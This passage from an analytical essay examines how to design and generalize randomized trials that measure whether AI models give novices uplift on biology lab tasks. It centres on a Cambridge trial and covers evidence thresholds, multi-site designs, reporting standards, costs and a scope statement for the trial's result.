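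Anthropic followed the more cautious rule in 2025. Gupta and colleagues instead required evidence of danger, calling uplift "material" only if the gains were statistically significant. This standard prevents restrictions based on chance findings, but it also rewards small trials, because a trial with fewer participants is less likely to find a significant effect. The cautious rule gives developers a reason to run larger trials, since only a precise result can show that an effect is small.

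The cautious rule would be impossible to satisfy if applied strictly, however. No trial can rule out uplift for every attacker, so a developer that demanded proof would have to treat every model as dangerous forever. Officials who ignored every trial that didn't represent attackers would have no trials left, and would have to rely on benchmarks and expert opinion. A trial with known limits is better evidence than an untested guess from either source, and the Cambridge trial showed that both could be badly wrong about novices.

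It is better to require stronger evidence for decisions that are harder to undo. Righetti makes a version of this argument in his post for METR. A company that hosts its own model can tighten the safeguards if a later trial finds large uplift, and a few months of higher risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely. He also advises companies to build and test safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need for them, because good filters take months to develop and early use helps reduce false positives. A null result could then justify keeping a tested safeguard in reserve, with a date for reviewing the decision.

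This reasoning fails for a model whose weights anyone can download, because the developer can't recall the copies or add safeguards to them later. The Cambridge result could reasonably support a company's decision to relax some filters on a model it hosts while it watches for misuse, but it would be much weaker support for releasing the weights of an equally capable model.

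## What would make the next trials easier to generalize from?

Researchers can design new trials so that applying the results elsewhere requires fewer assumptions. Some changes cost little, such as asking all participants the same questions about their experience. Others, such as running a trial at several sites, could cost millions of dollars.

### What people who run trials find difficult

Paskov and colleagues, a team led from RAND, contacted 53 people with experience of uplift studies in July and August 2025 and interviewed the 16 who agreed. Two researchers independently coded each transcript by theme, and the team sorted the answers into ten problems and nine remedies. It judged that six of the problems threaten external validity:

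- Studies answer a different question from the one decision-makers are asking.
- Recruits differ from the people of interest.
- Participants' skill with AI varies and keeps changing.
- Participants know whether they have AI, so their expectations may affect their work.
- Published reports leave out important details.
- Models and users change too quickly for researchers to compare results over time.

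Missing details may be the easiest problem to fix. One interviewee complained that readers of a company's model report often can't tell whether participants had a day or a week, or whether they took a multiple-choice exam or did a long planning exercise. Without these details, readers can't judge how closely a trial resembles another case. Interviewees did not expect to publish three of the 16 studies they discussed, because of commercial or security concerns.

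Another interviewee said that while their team was planning its experiment, the model it had tried out began refusing more requests without warning, and the team could no longer get the earlier version. If that happened halfway through a three-month trial, the result would combine the effects of two treatments.

These interviews are better evidence of what practitioners struggle with than of how much each problem distorts results. Fourteen of the 16 interviewees worked at American institutions, and only one worked for an AI company. The field is also small enough that two of the study's authors, including Hong, helped run the Cambridge trial.

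Most of the remedies concern a trial's design or analysis: shared tasks, agreed types of control group, training in AI use, fixed model versions, measures against cheating and statistical corrections afterwards. Interviewees also suggested using AI agents in place of human participants in pilots. Agents could cheaply reveal unclear instructions, but they can't do hands-on lab work such as pipetting, so such a pilot would not have shown how hard the Cambridge tasks were.

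Another suggestion was to learn from phased product releases. If a company gives some users a new model earlier than others for reasons unrelated to their skill, comparing the two groups comes close to a randomized trial at many sites. This could show how much AI helps working scientists in different laboratories. Researchers would learn little about attackers this way, because attackers don't report their results.

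### Reporting standards and the scope of a claim

*STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard from August 2025, has 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks. For example, developers must explain which threat model a test addresses and what score would show that a model has or lacks a dangerous capability. A model report earns one point for each criterion it meets fully and half a point for each it meets partly. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares recent model reports with the standard. A high score means only that a developer described its tests clearly, since a report on a badly designed test can earn full marks.

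The 28 criteria don't cover uplift trials, but an appendix offers preliminary advice on them. Researchers should explain how they defined "novice," how they recruited participants, what AI training they gave, whether safeguards were on and what size of effect the trial was too small to detect. If benchmark details are too dangerous to publish, developers can show them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and print its statement in the report. The same arrangement could work for trial details.

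The most useful requirement in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (May 2026) is that every study state its inferential scope: the people, task, organization and AI set-up for which the result is meant to hold, and the evidence that a wider claim would need. Reviewers can check claims against the sentence template described earlier, since a claim that doesn't fit it probably goes too far.

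Some of the 33 guidelines suit misuse trials less well. For example, they recommend treating a new finding as established only if P is below 0.005, rather than the usual 0.05. At 80% power, the stricter threshold requires about 70% more participants. Even the stronger Cambridge cell culture result, among people who attended regularly, would miss it (one-sided P = 0.025). A strict threshold guards against false claims that AI helps, but in misuse research, missing real uplift is the worse error. The guidelines' advice to report effect sizes and confidence intervals avoids this problem.

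The guidelines also call for researchers to report τ², described there as the variance of individual effects. An ordinary trial can't measure this, because each person works either with AI or without it.

According to the paper that proposes the framework, nobody has tested whether following it improves research, and it needs expert review and pilot studies before anyone uses it to inform policy. The requirement to state a scope needs less testing than the rest, because it takes only a paragraph to meet and doesn't commit researchers to claims they can't support.

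### One large site or several smaller ones?

A bigger trial at one site reduces chance error but not the error from that site being unusual. Suppose again that tau, the variation in true effects between sites, is 0.3 on the logarithmic scale, and that the standard error of the Cambridge estimate is 0.32. With *k* sites and *m* times as many participants in total as in Cambridge, the uncertainty about the average effect across all sites is

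*√(τ²/k + 0.32²/m)*

The last column of the table shows the resulting 95% range if the estimated risk ratio is 1.42, as it was in Cambridge.

| Sites | Total participants | Uncertainty (log scale) | Range for the average risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 153 | 0.44 | 0.60 to 3.4 |
| 1 | 612 | 0.34 | 0.73 to 2.8 |
| 4 | 153 | 0.35 | 0.71 to 2.8 |
| 4 | 612 | 0.22 | 0.92 to 2.2 |

Quadrupling the participants at one site, from 153 to 612, cuts the uncertainty from 0.44 to 0.34, and adding more people there could never bring it below 0.30. Spreading the 612 people over four sites cuts it to 0.22. Spreading only 153 people over four sites reduces it almost as much as quadrupling the participants at one site.

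The figures are somewhat optimistic for every design with more people, because part of the 0.32 comes from using only five tasks. Recruiting more participants for the same tasks would not reduce that part.

How much extra sites help also depends on tau. If tau is 0.1, which seems plausible for short written tasks, a trial of 612 people has an uncertainty of 0.19 at one site and 0.17 when split across four. Spending money on extra sites would therefore be more useful in laboratory trials than in trials of written plans.

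Four sites would still give a poor estimate of tau. Even if researchers knew the true effect at each site exactly, and those four effects had a standard deviation of 0.3, the 95% interval for tau would run from about 0.17 to 1.1. With ten sites, it would run from about 0.2 to 0.55. A four-site trial can therefore greatly improve the estimate of the average effect while leaving the range for any one new site uncertain.

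All of these calculations assume that the sites are a random sample of the places someone wants to know about. Laboratories that agree to host a trial are not a random sample of the places where attackers work. Four well-funded university laboratories might share a bias, as Opower's first ten sites did, and averaging their results would not remove it.

The best available alternative is to choose sites that differ in ways likely to matter. Researchers might run the trial at a university laboratory, a community laboratory with basic equipment, a site where staff answer questions and a site in a country where fewer people use chatbots. If AI helped about equally at all four, the result would be more convincing than agreement among four similar universities. If the results differed, researchers would know that local conditions matter, but not which ones, because four sites can differ in dozens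 of ways.

Researchers can find out which conditions matter by varying some of them at random within each site. For example, half of the people with AI could get four hours of training in using it and the other half 40 hours. Each site would then provide an estimate of how much training matters that isn't confounded by other differences between sites.

Extra sites also protect against accidents, because the same accident is unlikely to affect the same group at every site. In Cambridge, the AI and control groups worked in separate spaces, according to Hong and colleagues, so any difference between the spaces became part of the measured effect. STREAM's appendix warns that one participant can contaminate a shared laboratory hood and spoil others' samples. If that happened in the control group's space, AI would look more useful than it was.

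### Whom to recruit and what to ask them

Recruiting people with a wider range of expertise can make estimates of how uplift changes with expertise more precise, sometimes by as much as recruiting many more people would. In the Cambridge trial, each additional standard deviation of biology experience multiplied the odds ratio for cell culture by an estimated 0.68, with an interval from 0.34 to 1.36. If participants' experience had been spread twice as widely, a trial of the same size, 153 people, would have narrowed that interval to about 0.48 to 0.96, assuming the estimate and the trend stayed the same. With the original spread of experience, the trial would have needed about 612 people to be this precise.

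Trials that recruit people with a wider range of skill also need tasks with a wider range of difficulty. Experts have no room to improve on an easy task, and almost all novices fail a hard one with or without AI, as they did with the core sequence in Cambridge.

Researchers should also measure likely effect modifiers before they assign anyone to a group, as the 2026 guidelines recommend. Hong and colleagues collected their baseline surveys at the fifth session, when participants had begun work and knew whether they had AI. Four sessions with a chatbot could change how people describe their experience with such tools. Surveying participants before random assignment would avoid this problem with almost no extra effort.

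If different teams asked participants the same questions, they could also combine their data. STREAM's appendix suggests recording education, earlier work in biology or chemistry, experience with AI and some measure of reasoning ability. Shared questions would let researchers test the assumption behind reweighting, that similar people gain equally from AI at every site.

### Shared tasks, fixed models and separate steps

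Shared tasks would remove one of the main reasons that existing trials are hard to compare. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* is a partial example, because it took its questions from eight benchmarks, including the Virology Capabilities Test and LAB-Bench. Another team with access to those benchmarks could repeat the study with different people. But Paskov and colleagues warn that a shared library of tasks may lead researchers to measure what is easy to measure instead of what matters. Written questions are easier to share than laboratory work, so a library could worsen the existing imbalance between the two.

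Fixing the model version would make it clear which treatment a trial tested. Developers could promise to keep a version available and unchanged until the trial ends, or researchers could use a model with downloadable weights, which no company can alter or withdraw. Fixing the version makes a trial less realistic, however, because attackers can switch to a better model whenever one appears. Randomly assigning different models to participants would preserve some of the variety of models available to attackers and still show how much each one helps.

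Including one older model in every new trial would also help to separate the effect of a better model from the effect of a different site. Suppose a model raises success by 5 percentage points at one site, and a later trial elsewhere finds a gain of 8 points from the same model and 12 from a newer one. Comparing the 12 points with the original 5 would suggest that the newer model adds 7 points over the older one, but the later trial shows that it adds only 4.

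Recording each step separately lets readers apply a result to threat models that the trial's designers didn't have in mind. Someone worried about a novice who hires a technician could look only at the planning steps. Hong and colleagues named one intermediate milestone for each task in advance, but most came late in the task and so revealed little about early progress. They later divided the tasks into 22 steps. Naming such steps before the trial would make the analysis more credible, because nobody could suspect the researchers of choosing divisions that suited the results.

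### Money, staff and secrecy

The Cambridge trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant. In his post for METR, Righetti argues that this is comparable to the cost of leading biology benchmarks, which he puts at $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. Benchmarks can be rerun on every new model, but he points out that models beat most of them within months.

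Righetti also writes that most of a trial's costs are fixed, so adding another AI model is straightforward once participants have been recruited. This is a better argument for testing several models at one site than for adding sites, because each new site needs its own laboratory, safety training, ethics approval and staff. Four copies of the Cambridge trial at full price would cost $7.6 million, although later copies should be cheaper because the tasks already exist. Spreading 153 people over four sites would avoid the cost of extra participants, but each site would have only about 38, too few to draw useful conclusions about that site alone.

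Righetti considers skilled staff a bigger constraint than money, especially people who are good at running operations. One experienced team could travel from site to site, but this would make the sites more alike, since they would normally have different staff. Training local teams would better test whether a result depends on who runs the trial.

Local teams would also have to agree on every change to the protocol. On the second day in Cambridge, so few participants had met the pipetting standard that the organizers introduced a lower one for moving on to the next tasks. If only one of four sites made such a change, the sites would no longer be running the same trial. Piloting the protocol at one site first would catch some of these problems.

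Safety and secrecy also add work. The Cambridge organizers obtained approval from an ethics board and had outside experts in biosecurity, virology and national security assess the risks of publishing. With more sites, more people would see sensitive material. Some of the interviewees' remedies would help, such as giving full details only to approved researchers and publishing a shorter version for everyone else.

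### Trials twice a year

Righetti proposes fitting trials around release schedules by running large ones about twice a year, with several models in each, and relying on benchmarks in between. AI companies could share the cost, or government institutes could run the trials. At the Cambridge price, two trials a year would cost $3.8 million.

A regular schedule would be a large improvement on occasional trials, but some results would still arrive late. A model released just after one trial begins would not be tested until the next, almost six months later. That trial would take two months to run and two more to analyze, so the result would arrive about ten months after the release. At the rate of releases during the Cambridge trial, more than 20 leading models would come out in that time.

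Righetti mentions another possibility, a continuous trial in which researchers keep recruiting participants as new models appear. This would shorten the wait, although each model would have fewer participants at first. Moving a regular trial between sites would also build up evidence on how much results vary between sites, at little more than the cost of staying in one place. Researchers would need to return to an earlier site now and then to tell differences between sites from changes over time.

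Righetti accepts that his proposal fails when a release can't be reversed, when the stakes between trials are too high, or when the gap between trials is too long. Publishing a model's weights can't be reversed, so the trial would have to come first. The developer could offer the model through its own servers during the trial and publish the weights afterwards, which would delay their release by perhaps four months.

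Even that would not settle the matter, because people can modify a downloaded model and build tools around it for years. A trial before release should at least test a version without safeguards and give participants the best tools available, though its result would still not reflect what users learn later.

Regular trials with novices would also not measure how much AI helps other attackers, such as experts. Righetti wants researchers to start piloting expert trials now because they are harder to run. Expert teams are difficult to recruit, and success at new research is harder to define than success at an established laboratory procedure.

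### A scope statement for the Cambridge trial

The main result of the Cambridge trial fits the 2026 template. Among 153 adults from the Boston area with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, assignment to mid-2025 AI models without safety classifiers changed completion of three core tasks by an estimated −1.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval −9.9 to 6.9), compared with the internet without AI tools, over eight weeks in one fully equipped laboratory.

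A full scope statement would also distinguish between wider claims people might make by adding only an assumption to a figure from the trial and those for which the trial provides no starting figure.

| Claim | Status | Reason, or assumption needed |
|---|---|---|
| AI did not raise these novices' completion rate by 10 points or more | Supported | The interval ends at 6.9 points |
| AI made no difference to these novices | Not supported | The interval allows a doubling of their success rate |
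| Similar novices in another well-equipped laboratory would gain about as much | Needs an assumption | Effects vary little between laboratories |
| Novices would gain little if they had a year | Needs an assumption | Practice with AI does not increase its benefit |
| Novices would gain little from 2026 models | Needs an assumption | Better advice would not lead to many more successes |
| Trained biologists would gain little | Not addressed | The trial excluded them |
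| Novices could not set up a laboratory and complete the whole process | Not addressed | Staff supplied the laboratory, and the tasks were separate |
| AI has not increased the number of attacks | Not addressed | The trial did not measure how many people try |

The assumption about 2026 models already looks doubtful, because Rodriguez and colleagues found that newer models avoid several of the mistakes that held participants back.

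Hong and colleagues discuss many of these limits in their paper, but most readers will see only the abstract. It gives the dates, the number of participants and the fact that they were novices, but leaves out that they all worked in one laboratory.
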